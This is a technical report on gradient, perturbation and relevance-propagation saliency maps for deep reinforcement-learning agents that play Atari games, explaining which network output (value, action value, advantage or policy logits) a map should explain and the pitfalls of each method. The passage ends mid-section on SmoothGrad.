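# Gradient, perturbation and relevance-propagation saliency maps for Atari agents

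## Atari agents and what a saliency map of one shows

A saliency map is an image that shows which parts of a neural network's input affect one of its outputs. Each pixel or small region gets a number, and large numbers appear as bright patches over the original picture. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers and later applied them to reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Much of that later work is about agents that take the pixels on the screen as input and play games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977.

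A game-playing agent picks a move and, in most designs, also estimates future reward. These two outputs can depend on different parts of the same screen, so readers need to know which one a saliency map explains before they can interpret it.

### The screen as the network receives it

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced an interface that connects learning programs to an Atari emulator, and most Atari research has used it since. The emulator produces a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours, 60 times per second of play. The agent chooses one of up to 18 joystick actions, and its reward is usually the change in the score.

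Breakout, the running example here, needs only four of those actions: move the paddle left, move it right, press the button that releases the ball, or do nothing. The ball bounces between the paddle and a wall of bricks. Each brick it hits disappears and scores points, and the player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle.

Agents rarely work on the raw screen. The usual preprocessing goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 × 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. Their agent chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it on the frames between. In Space Invaders they used every third frame, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth. The network received the last four processed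 frames as an 84 × 84 × 4 stack, or 28,224 numbers.

The agent receives a stack of frames because a single frame doesn't show motion. One frame of Breakout shows where the ball is, but not whether it is rising or falling. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) lists stacking among the three most common preprocessing steps and notes that it lets an agent detect the direction in which objects move. The other two are frame skipping, which makes learning easier and the program faster, and merging two successive frames into one, which keeps objects visible when the console draws them only on every other frame.

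The ball is in a different place in each of the four stacked frames, and a method that scores every input number produces one map per frame. If someone adds these maps together and lays the sum over the latest frame, a patch of empty background can light up because the ball was there a fraction of a second earlier.

### Return, values and policy

The quantities that these networks estimate all derive from the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

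Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) used γ = 0.99. With that value, a reward of 1 for breaking a brick 40 decisions from now adds 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, to the return.

A policy, π(a|s), is the agent's rule for acting: the probability that it takes action a in state s. For present purposes the state is whatever the network receives, such as the stack of four frames. Three further quantities follow, with E standing for the average over everything that might happen next if the agent keeps to its policy:

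- state value, V(s) = E[Rₜ | s], the return to expect from this state;
- action value, Q(s,a) = E[Rₜ | s, a], the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards;
- advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), how much better or worse action a is than the baseline V(s).

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes the advantage as a "relative measure of the importance of each action". The advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy.

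Some agents hold their policy in the form of logits, one raw number z(a) per action, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

π(a|s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Suppose that in Breakout the ball is falling towards a spot to the left of the paddle. With invented numbers, the quantities might look like this:

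| Action | Logit | Probability | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.16 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 2.4 | −0.44 |
| Button | 0 | 0.10 | 2.4 | −0.44 |
| Right | −1 | 0.04 | 2.0 | −0.84 |

The state value is the average of the action values weighted by the probabilities, about 2.84. Moving left is the best choice, but the gap between its value and that of doing nothing is small compared with the values themselves. Most of each action value reflects that the game is going reasonably well whatever the paddle does in the next instant. Adding the same amount to all four values (a common shift) would not change the choice of action.

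The meaning of V(s) also depends on how the agent was rewarded in training. In Breakout, bricks in the upper rows are worth more points than those in the lower rows. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 during training. For an agent trained this way, V(s), and therefore a saliency map of it, reflects a discounted count of bricks more closely than a forecast of the score.

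### Two kinds of agent

Both kinds of agent in this literature begin with convolutional layers, whose small filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns. A common version, which Wang and colleagues also used, has three such layers. The first applies 32 filters, each 8 × 8 pixels, in steps of four pixels, and the next two combine the results over wider areas. Each unit in the third layer depends on a 36 × 36 pixel patch of the screen, and the units still form a coarse grid matching the screen's layout. Fully connected layers then mix information from across the grid. The two kinds of agent differ in their final outputs.

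A deep Q-network, or DQN, has one output for each action, and the outputs are the action values. In Breakout it computes four numbers from one stack of frames, and the agent takes the action with the highest, apart from occasional random moves. Nothing in the output is labelled as the state value or as the policy: the policy is implicit in which number is largest. (A variant, the dueling network, computes value and advantage in two separate streams before adding them.)

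An actor-critic agent has two output heads. The actor produces logits, which a softmax converts into the policy, and the critic outputs a single number, V(s). Mnih and colleagues introduced the best-known version for Atari, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in 2016. In their network, the two heads share every layer except the last. A pixel can therefore influence both heads through the same shared units but matter much more to one than the other, because each head weights those units differently.

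Unlike most Atari agents, the actor-critic agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) receive a single 80 × 80 frame at a time and carry information about earlier frames in a memory layer of 256 units. The network outputs one logit for each action (four in Breakout) and one value. A saliency map of the current frame doesn't show what the memory contributes, such as the speed of the ball.

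### A map of one number

Let f(s) be a single number that the network computes from its input s, such as the state value, the action value of "left", or one logit. A saliency map of f gives each pixel i a score S(i) for how much f depends on that pixel in state s. Different choices of f give different maps for the same network and screen. A policy consists of several numbers, so mapping it requires first choosing one or combining them into a single score.

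*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) sorts the existing methods into three families, each based on a different sense of "depends on".

The first family scores each pixel i by the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, often without its sign. This measures how fast f would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. The calculation takes little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every pixel. However, the derivative describes only tiny changes, which may not resemble anything that could happen in the game.

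Methods in the second family divide up the value of f itself. They assign the full value to the output unit, split it among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeat this layer by layer down to the pixels. Different splitting rules produce different maps. Like computing the derivative, this requires access to the network's internals.

The third family alters the input. The researcher blurs, blacks out or otherwise replaces one part of the screen, runs the network again, and records how much f changes. Repeating this across the screen produces the map. This takes many runs per frame, but it works on any agent, since it uses only inputs and outputs. Removing information without adding some is difficult. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square pasted over part of an image adds its own edges and colour.

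Gradient, perturbation and relevance-propagation methods can score the same pixels differently, even in a network with only two. Let f = 2x₁ + x₂, where the first pixel is black (x₁ = 0) and the second is white (x₂ = 1), so f = 1. The gradient gives the pixels scores of 2 and 1. Relevance propagation divides the output by contribution and gives 0 and 1, because the black pixel adds nothing. In a perturbation test, painting each pixel black in turn changes f by 0 and 1, while painting each one white changes it by 2 and 0. All of these scores describe f correctly, but they assume different changes to the input or different starting points. In a real agent with thousands of pixels, the same disagreement determines whether the map highlights dark background or bright objects.

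### Why Atari

Researchers who wanted to explain deep reinforcement learning agents turned to Atari agents partly because they were already available. Machado and colleagues give three reasons why the games are suitable for testing agents: they are varied, they are interesting and challenging for people, and they were made by an independent party, so experimenters could not bias them towards a favoured method.

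The games also suit saliency maps. Their screens show a few distinct objects on a plain background, and the rules are quick to learn. A viewer who sees the ball and paddle highlighted in Breakout can judge whether that is plausible more easily than with a map of a robot's camera image. The games are also repeatable, because the original console had no source of randomness, and in the first version of the emulator the state of the game and the agent's action fully determined what came next. Bellemare and colleagues also added commands to save the exact state of a game and restore it later. Two methods can therefore explain the same agent in the same frame, and any difference between their maps comes from the methods.

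Machado and colleagues warn that if a game always unfolds in the same way, an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Such an agent might depend very little on the ball, even in a game where the ball is central, and a saliency map that didn't highlight the ball would then be correct. To discourage memorising, they added "sticky actions" to a later version of the emulator, which at random repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one. Accurate maps of agents trained with and without this feature may differ, even when the agents play equally well.

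### Where, but not how

If the ball lights up in a saliency map of the Breakout agent's action, then changing the ball's pixels would change that output, though what counts as a change depends on the method. The viewer cannot tell from the map what the network does with those pixels. It might compute the ball's angle, or just its height, or compare its position with the paddle's, and all three would produce a bright ball. Many methods also discard the sign, so the viewer cannot tell whether the ball raised or lowered the output. Greydanus and colleagues concede that researchers will need many techniques to explain the "how" and "why" of a policy, and that saliency is one of them.

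A saliency map can also look convincing without showing which pixels the agent's output depends on. Huber and colleagues call a map's accuracy in this respect fidelity, and they observe that studies with human viewers may measure only how convincing the map looks. Checking fidelity requires measurements on the network itself. This is harder for agents than for classifiers, because an agent's decision may aim at a distant reward that has no trace on the current screen. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers have mostly used these maps for exploration and rarely for systematic measurement. A bright patch is best treated as a hypothesis about the agent, to be tested by other means.

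A saliency map of an Atari agent can help explain why the agent chose an action or why it assigned a particular value to a state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) groups more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of play, or a single action in a given situation. Explanations of an agent's choice of action belong to the third group. The survey has no separate category for explanations of value, although the critic's estimate is as much an output of the network as the actor's choice. In Breakout, the two explanations should differ, because the ball's position relative to the paddle should govern the next move, while the remaining bricks should matter more to future reward. The maps made by Greydanus and colleagues support such a difference in general, as the regions most salient to the actor were usually very different from those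 most salient to the critic.

With a DQN, it is harder to separate how good the state is from how good an action is, because every action value combines the two. The first step is therefore to choose which output to explain, followed by the method and then its settings, such as the size of the patch to alter and what to replace it with. Comparing the result with other maps makes sense only after these choices, because if two maps differ in both output and method, it is impossible to tell which one caused the difference between them.

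## Choosing the output to explain: value, action value, advantage or policy

Many Atari games show the player's score at the edge of the screen. Unless preprocessing crops it out, the score can help a network predict future reward. In Breakout, for instance, a high score usually means that few bricks remain. But the score should not affect whether the paddle moves left or right next. Whether a saliency map highlights the score therefore depends heavily on which output the researcher chooses to explain, whatever the method.

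### Changes that affect every action equally

Suppose that a DQN playing Breakout computes the four action values from the earlier example, and that a researcher hides first the score and then the ball. With invented numbers, the outputs might change like this:

| Screen | Left | Nothing | Button | Right | Mean | Left minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.45 | 0.55 |
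| Score hidden | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 0.55 |
| Ball hidden | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0 |

Hiding the score lowers every action value by 0.5, so "left" is still the best move by the same margin. Hiding the ball leaves the mean unchanged but gives all four moves the same value, which lowers the value of "left" by 0.55. A map of the action value of "left" would therefore show the score and the ball about equally bright. A map of the mean would show only the score, and a map of the last column would show only the ball.

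If a change to the screen adds the same amount c to every action value, the state value also moves by c, because it is an average of the action values (assuming the action probabilities stay the same). The c then cancels in the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). It also cancels in a softmax over the action values, because exp(Q + c) = exp(c) · exp(Q), and the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The greedy action doesn't change either, because the largest action value remains the largest.

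*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument with a chess position. The chess engine Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it worsens White's prospects whatever the next move, so the state value and the action values change substantially. A method that scores pieces by how much either value changes therefore marks the queen as important to the bishop's move. Puri and colleagues argue that the queen should score low, because removing it affects all moves about equally.

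The value that all actions share can be much larger than the differences between them. For an agent trained on Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of only 0.04 between the best and second-best actions. A method that divides up the action value would distribute about 15 units over the screen, and the gap that decides the move would make up less than 0.3% of that. This ratio is only a hint for gradient and perturbation methods, because they measure how an output changes, and a large output need not change much. The ratio also depends on how the agent learned. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) added a final layer that lets all actions share a common baseline, which widened the gap relative to the average action value in most of 57 Atari games.

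A map of the chosen action's value correctly maps the agent's estimate of the return after that move, but it is a mistake to read it as an explanation of why the agent chose that move over the others.

### Three ways to combine value and advantage

The dueling network computes the shared part and the action-specific part separately. In the version that Wang and colleagues built, the convolutional layers feed two streams, each with its own fully connected layer of 512 units. The value stream outputs a single number, here called B(s), and the advantage stream outputs one number per action, X(s,a). Wang and colleagues call these outputs V and A, but this report uses different letters because neither has to equal the state value or the advantage as defined earlier. A last step combines the streams into action values. Training compares only those action values with their targets, so the combining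 formula alone determines what each stream's output represents.

Wang and colleagues discuss three formulas for n actions, with b running over all of them:

- plain sum: Q(s,a) = B(s) + X(s,a);
- maximum subtracted: Q(s,a) = B(s) + X(s,a) − max X(s,b);
- mean subtracted: Q(s,a) = B(s) + X(s,a) − (1/n) Σ X(s,b).

With the plain sum, the action values do not determine the two streams, which statisticians call an identifiability problem. Adding 7 to B(s) and subtracting 7 from every X(s,a) leaves every action value unchanged. Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* that infinitely many splits are valid and that an algorithm has no clear way to choose between them. The amount moved from one stream to the other can also differ from screen to screen. If it depends on the brightness of a background patch, that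 patch will appear in the maps of both streams even though it has no effect on any action value. Wang and colleagues also found that networks using the plain sum performed poorly.

Subtracting the maximum removes this freedom. For the best action the bracketed difference is zero, so B(s) equals the largest action value, which is the state value of an agent that always takes the best action. But the chosen action's advantage is now zero on every screen, so its gradient map is blank, and its perturbation map shows only changes large enough to make a different action the best. To explain the choice, a researcher would have to map the difference in value between the chosen action and another action.

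Wang and colleagues used the mean in all their reported experiments because it made training more stable. When the formula is summed over all n actions, the terms X(s,a) minus their mean add up to zero, which leaves Σ Q(s,a) = n B(s). The "value" stream of such a network is therefore the plain average of the action values, as Nagarajan and colleagues show. In the Breakout example, that average is 2.45, while the largest action value is 3.0 and the average weighted by the policy is 2.84.

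Wang and colleagues describe the streams as "off-target by a constant". This offset is the same for all actions on one screen but varies between screens, so it affects saliency maps. It equals the chosen action's value minus the mean value across actions. In the example, the offset was 0.55 with the ball in view and 0 with the ball hidden, and a map of the largest action value shows the ball but a map of the value stream doesn't.

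The mean action value can also change while the largest stays the same. If an object lowers the values of the three other actions by 1 each and leaves the largest, "left", at 3.0, the mean falls by 0.75. A map of the value stream can thus highlight dangers that matter only after moves the agent would never make.

### The offset in the raw advantage stream

Subtracting the mean determines B(s) but not X(s,a). In the Breakout example, raw outputs of 0.55, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.45 give the right action values, and so do 10.55, 9.95, 9.95 and 9.55, because the subtraction removes the extra 10. If that extra amount varies with the screen, a map of X(s,a) will include pixels that don't affect any action value.

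Training does not remove the offset. Daley and colleagues worked out the learning rule for the simplest case, in which the agent stores values in a table instead of using a network. When an outcome is better than expected, the rule raises the raw advantage of the action taken by an amount proportional to 1 − 1/n and lowers each of the other n − 1 by an amount proportional to 1/n. These changes add up to zero, so the mean raw advantage stays at its initial value throughout training.

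The same algebra partly applies to networks. Under plain gradient descent, the average of the output layer's weights over all actions keeps its random starting value, while the features those weights multiply keep changing. Optimisers that scale each weight's step separately break the exact equality, but the average still serves no purpose. The offset is therefore a random combination of learned features. Since those features respond to balls, bricks and enemies, a map contaminated by the offset can look plausible.

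Wang and colleagues made the best-known saliency maps of a dueling network, for the driving game Enduro. Their formula for the advantage map differentiates the advantage estimate of the best action without subtracting the mean, so, read literally, it maps the raw output X(s,a) of the advantage stream. The centred advantage, X(s,a) minus the mean of X over all actions, is safer to use. By the formula that combines the two streams, it equals Q(s,a) minus the mean of Q over all actions, so a researcher can compute it from the action values without access to the network's internal layers.

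Computing the centred advantage this way also works for variants in which the streams have other meanings. Daley and colleagues propose one that uses the plain sum of the two streams and penalises large outputs from either. In its table-based form, starting from zero, the value output converges to the sum of the action values divided by n + 1, which is 1.96 in the Breakout example. The raw advantages are then 1.04, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.04, each of which includes an offset of 0.49 that does not affect the choice between actions. The action values are unchanged, so the centred advantage is still 0.55.

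### Splitting the output of a plain DQN

Many agents have no separate streams to map, and there is now less reason to choose the dueling design for performance. In the comparison by Nagarajan and colleagues on 57 games, it did no better overall than a DQN trained with current optimiser settings. The identity above still gives a method for any network that outputs action values. Let a* be the chosen action on the unaltered screen.

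- To explain the value estimate, map the largest action value or the mean of all action values.
- To explain the choice, map Q(s,a*) minus the mean of all action values.

If the mean action value is used as the state value, Q(s,a*) is the sum of the two mapped quantities, the mean and the advantage of a*. The maximum is closer to the state value of an agent that plays its best move, but it includes that move's advantage over the others. Gradient maps of the maximum and Q(s,a*) are the same unless two actions tie for best. Perturbation maps of the two can differ, because hiding a region may make another action the best. If hiding a region lowers the value of "left" from 3.0 to 2.2 while "nothing" stays at 2.4, the action value of "left" drops by 0.8 and the maximum by only 0.6.

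The subtraction has to come before any step that discards signs. A pixel that raises all action values equally cancels reliably in the absolute gradient of the difference, but not in the difference between two maps of absolute gradients. With n actions, one backward pass is enough if it starts with a weight of 1 − 1/n on the chosen action's output and −1/n on each of the others. Perturbation methods need no extra runs, since each run already returns every action value.

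Published saliency maps have not always separated the value of the state from the choice of action. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) computes its pixel and object maps from the chosen action's value, so a bright object may have raised or lowered the value of the state whatever the agent did. Huber and colleagues separate the two when testing maps, using the advantage for the choice of action and the action value for the state value.

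Subtracting the mean also has a weakness, because it gives bad actions as much weight as good ones. If a change to the screen lowers "right" from 2.0 to 0, the centred advantage of "left" rises from 0.55 to 1.05, even though its margin over the next-best action is still 0.6. Mapping that margin instead avoids the problem, but if the agent can choose among all 18 joystick actions, several have the same effect in Breakout, and the next-best action may just be another way of moving left.

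If the score digits stay bright in a map of the centred advantage, they probably affect which action the agent chooses. For example, an agent that has memorised a sequence of moves could depend on the digits to track how far through the sequence it is.

### Logits and probabilities of an actor

As with the raw advantage stream, adding the same amount to all of an actor's logits leaves the policy unchanged. Logits of 2, 0, 0 and −1 give the same policy as 7, 5, 5 and 4. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, study image classifiers, which also end in a softmax. They show that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the probabilities or the training loss. They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

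*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a classifier altered to add the same multiple of the activity in one corner of its last pooling layer to every logit. The logits then depend strongly on that corner, but the probabilities do not change. Even without such tampering, ordinary training doesn't determine the shared offset in an Atari agent's logits. The derivative of log π(a|s) is 1 − π(a|s) with respect to the logit of action a and −π(b|s) with respect to the logit of each other action b. These derivatives add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change log π(a|s).

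Blur saliency, the perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues, scores a region by half the sum of the squared changes in all logits. If blurring a region shifts all four Breakout logits by 1, the region scores 2 even though the policy is exactly as before. The score splits neatly. With Δ(a) for the change in the logit of action a and m for the mean change,

½ Σ Δ(a)² = ½ Σ (Δ(a) − m)² + ½ n m².

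Only the first term on the right concerns the policy, and a researcher can drop the second at no cost in computation.

Mapping a probability instead of a logit also removes the common shift, as its gradient shows:

∂π(a|s)/∂xᵢ = π(a|s) · [∂z(a)/∂xᵢ − Σ π(b|s) ∂z(b)/∂xᵢ].

A shift adds the same amount to both terms in the bracket. Accordingly, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes models that behave identically near a given input and have the same gradient map after the softmax, but very different maps before it. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording changes in probability or accuracy for perturbation tests.

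Maps of the probability π(a|s) fade to almost nothing for the agent's most confident moves, because the weighted average in the bracket is almost equal to ∂z(a)/∂xᵢ when π(a|s) is close to 1. This may partly explain why Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from logits. The log-odds of the chosen action, log[π(a|s) / (1 − π(a|s))], avoid both problems. They equal z(a) − log Σ exp z(b), where the sum covers only the other actions, so a shift common to all logits cancels and high confidence alone does not make the map fade. Improbable actions also have little effect on the log-odds, whereas subtracting the mean of all logits from z(a) gives every action equal weight in that mean.

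### Layers that actor and critic share

When an actor and critic share layers, a saliency map distinguishes policy from value only if it is computed from one of the two outputs. Suppose the last shared layer has two units, one that responds to the ball and one that responds to the score. The logit for "left" gives them weights of 2 and 0, and the critic gives them weights of 0.5 and 3. A map computed from the logit shows the ball, while one computed from the critic shows mostly the score. A map of the shared layer's overall activity uses neither set of weights, so it shows both objects whichever output the researcher wants to explain. Dueling networks have the same problem because their last convolutional layer feeds both the value and advantage streams.

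When the policy and value heads share a layer, a saliency map can still explain one head's output if it weights each unit in that layer by the unit's effect on that output. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* computes a map for each important neuron in the final hidden layer and weights it by that neuron's relevance to the output, keeping enough neurons to cover 90% of the total relevance. For an actor-critic agent, the result depends on whether the relevance scores come from the policy head or the value head.

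A saliency map of a single raw logit can show features that do not affect the policy, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Features that the network learned for the critic, such as the score unit, can appear in the map for this reason. The logits can all give the score unit a similar weight, since training the actor does not push their average weight towards zero. Centring the logits, or using the log-odds, removes this shared contribution.

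Sharing also affects which features the trunk learns. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shared representation can become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy when the critic's error dominates training. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one representation generally cannot be optimal for both heads. In their example, an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line only has to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject to act well, but its expected return also depends on how many parts are still to come.

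Garcin and colleagues tested the idea by giving the actor and critic separate trunks and measuring what information each contained. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Compared with a shared trunk, the actor's trunk held 23% more information about which action the agent had taken, and the critic's held 48% less. Both held more information about value, by 37% for the actor and 41% for the critic. An actor with its own trunk can therefore still represent things that predict reward, so a highlighted game score in an actor's saliency map is not necessarily a by-product of sharing layers with a critic.

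## Gradient maps: Jacobian saliency on dueling networks and its variants

The quickest way to map a chosen output is to differentiate it with respect to the screen. Wang and colleagues did this for their dueling network, using a method that Karen Simonyan and colleagues had published for image classifiers in 2013. Later papers call the result Jacobian saliency, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs.

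### From the network to the red overlay

In the notation used above, B(s) is the output of the value stream and X(s,a) the raw output of the advantage stream for action a. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a stack of frames s.
2. Pick the number to explain, either B(s) or X(s,a*), where a* is the action with the highest advantage.
3. Run a backward pass from that number to get its derivative with respect to every pixel in every frame.
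4. Take absolute values, which gives |∇B(s)| or |∇X(s,a*)|.
5. Put the greyscale frame in the green and blue channels of a colour image and the map in the red channel.

The overlay makes a high-scoring pixel look red only where the frame is dark. Where the frame is bright, the three color channels add up to white, so a high score stands out less on a bright object than on a dark background.

Each map takes one backward pass, so mapping both streams takes two, and the researcher needs the network's weights.

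### Two moments of Enduro

Wang and colleagues show both maps for two moments of Enduro. In the first, there is no car in front, and the value map highlights the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map highlights very little. In the second, a car is immediately ahead, and the advantage map highlights it. They explain that steering hardly matters on an empty road, but a car on the horizon can affect later reward.

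Two hand-picked frames can show that this network's streams sometimes depend on different pixels, but not how often this happens or whether it holds for another network trained on the same game. Testing that would require collecting many frames with and without a car ahead and comparing how much of each map falls on cars, horizon and score.

The nearly blank advantage map for an empty road also shows only that making a patch of road slightly brighter would barely change the advantages. A car appearing there could still change them substantially.

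Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about an agent's behaviour using saliency maps as evidence. Experiments had verified only 7% of such claims, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Maps from a second game give the Enduro result some support. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, mapped both streams of a dueling network for Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. As expected, the advantage map had somewhat more signal on the submarine, and the value map had more on the oxygen bar. But both maps were very noisy, and these too are single frames.

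### Gradient maps of plain DQNs

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) applied the method to DQNs without separate streams. Their maps were part of a tool that plotted 120,000 game states in two dimensions, with states close together if they produced similar activity in the last hidden layer. Clicking on a state showed its frame and saliency map.

For Seaquest, Zahavy and colleagues show saliency maps for three frames in which a diver is available. The map highlights the diver in the first frame, where the agent shoots at it, and both the diver and an enemy in the second. It does not highlight the diver in the third. They conclude that the agent had not learned what divers are for and sometimes treated them as enemies. The maps show only that the network's output was sensitive to the diver's pixels in two of the three frames. The rest of their analysis provides better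 evidence, since the value estimate did not rise when a diver was available or on board, and the agent never collected more than two divers.

Zahavy and colleagues also used gradient maps to investigate a failure in Breakout. Clearing the first wall of bricks earns 448 points and brings up a second wall, and only the score distinguishes the two screens. The best agents of the time stopped at around 450 of the 896 available points. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the networks relied too much on the score digits and so failed to generalise to the second screen. Consistent with this, their maps of the value gradient highlighted the digits in several games.

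This shows that the value estimate depended on the score, but not that the paddle's movements depended on it. Zahavy and colleagues suggested testing this by training an agent without the score pixels. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a weaker test in Breakout, where changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on how well four kinds of agent played. Their value estimates may still have changed, because a shift common to all actions doesn't affect play. The agents may also still have used the score, because recolouring a number doesn't change its shape.

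### Why the maps look scattered

Rosynski and colleagues tested plain gradients on four agents and two games. They found the maps noisy in every case, and stray pixels often obscured the important objects. Several properties of derivatives and networks contribute to this noise.

For a small change δ to the screen,

f(s + δ) ≈ f(s) + Σ δᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Removing the ball is a large change, and the approximation can fail completely. Suppose that f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2b), where b is the brightness of the ball, from 0 to 1. ReLU, the function that these networks apply between layers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. f is 1 with a fully bright ball and 0 with no ball. Yet the derivative at b = 1 is zero, because f has already reached its maximum and dimming the ball slightly doesn't change it, an effect called saturation. At b = 0.25 the derivative is 2, so a gradient map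 would highlight a faint ball and miss a bright one.

ReLU units also make the gradient change abruptly. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function of the pixels, and the gradient is the list of that function's coefficients. When a slight change to the screen switches a unit, the coefficients change. Two almost identical frames can therefore have almost the same output but different maps.

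The first layer adds a fine texture to the map. In the common network described earlier, each filter's positions overlap, so most pixels lie under four of them. With 32 filters, the derivative for one pixel is a sum of up to 128 terms. The pixel next to it has different weights in the same filters, so its derivative can differ in size or sign even when both pixels belong to the same object.

The gradient does not have to look like anything from the game. Viewed as an image, it is the small change to the frame that raises the output most for its size. Training adjusts the network only on frames that occur in play, and does little to control how the output responds to specks and stripes that never occur. Greydanus and colleagues say they developed a perturbation method because these maps were of poor quality.

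### Signs, absolute values and brightness

Gradient maps also vary with how the researcher turns derivatives into scores. Here are invented derivatives of the value estimate for four pixels in Breakout:

| Pixel | Brightness | Derivative | Absolute value | Derivative × brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Background beside the ball | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Brick | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
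| Gap in the bricks | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The signed derivative shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output. Rosynski and colleagues kept the signs, drawing positive values in green and negative ones in red. In Breakout, their maps for the earlier frames in the stack had positive values where the ball used to be and negative values around its current position. This pattern would be useful for detecting motion. They point out that adding the signed maps of all four frames would cancel much of the pattern.

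Wang and colleagues used absolute values, which prevent this cancellation but make the ball and the dark pixels beside it look alike, so the highlighted patch looks bigger than the ball.

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's brightness (gradient times input) makes maps look much cleaner, partly because every black pixel scores zero, whatever the network has learned. In Breakout, only the drawn objects remain. This can hide what matters most to the value estimate. Zahavy and colleagues found that the estimate rises as the agent digs a tunnel through the bricks and peaks when the tunnel is complete. Gradient times input can't highlight the tunnel because it consists of black pixels.

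The product of an input and its gradient can be read as that input's contribution to the output. On one linear piece of the network, f(s) = Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + c, where c comes from the biases in each layer, so the scores add up to the output minus c. Like relevance propagation, the method therefore divides up the output instead of measuring its sensitivity.

Actor-critic agents also need a starting weight for each logit when the backward pass begins from several logits. Greydanus and colleagues' published code for their Breakout agent uses a weight of 1 for the critic, but weights the actor's logits by their own values. This gives the gradient of ½ Σ z(a)², which changes when all logits shift equally. With logits of 7, 5, 5 and 4, the map would mostly show what the four logits have in common. A map of the log-odds would avoid this.

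The code then squares the derivatives, so a pixel with twice the derivative gets four times the score. For display, it multiplies the critic's map by 15 but doesn't scale the actor's, so readers can't tell which head depends more on a pixel by comparing the brightness of the two colours.

### Guided backpropagation

Rosynski and colleagues got their clearest maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. In Breakout, the value stream's map was stronger at the top of the wall, where a breakthrough lets the ball score many points, and the advantage stream's map was slightly stronger on the paddle.

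The maps also helped them find programming errors. One of their Seaquest networks seemed to work, scoring more than 3,000 points, about as much as a comparable network. But the map of its value stream was strong and chaotic, which led them to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the two streams. This is evidence that the maps reflect something about the trained network, although Julius Adebayo and colleagues had argued from tests on image classifiers that guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the edges in the picture.

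Guided backpropagation is less suitable for separating policy from value. Suppose a pixel feeds two hidden units equally, and one raises the output as much as the other lowers it. The true derivative is zero, but guided backpropagation keeps only the positive path and highlights the pixel. Subtracting the mean action value relies on this kind of cancellation, so a feature that affects all actions equally can reappear in a guided map of the centred advantage.

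### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad deals with jumps in the gradient by averaging. It adds random noise to the screen, computes the gradient, and repeats this with new noise:

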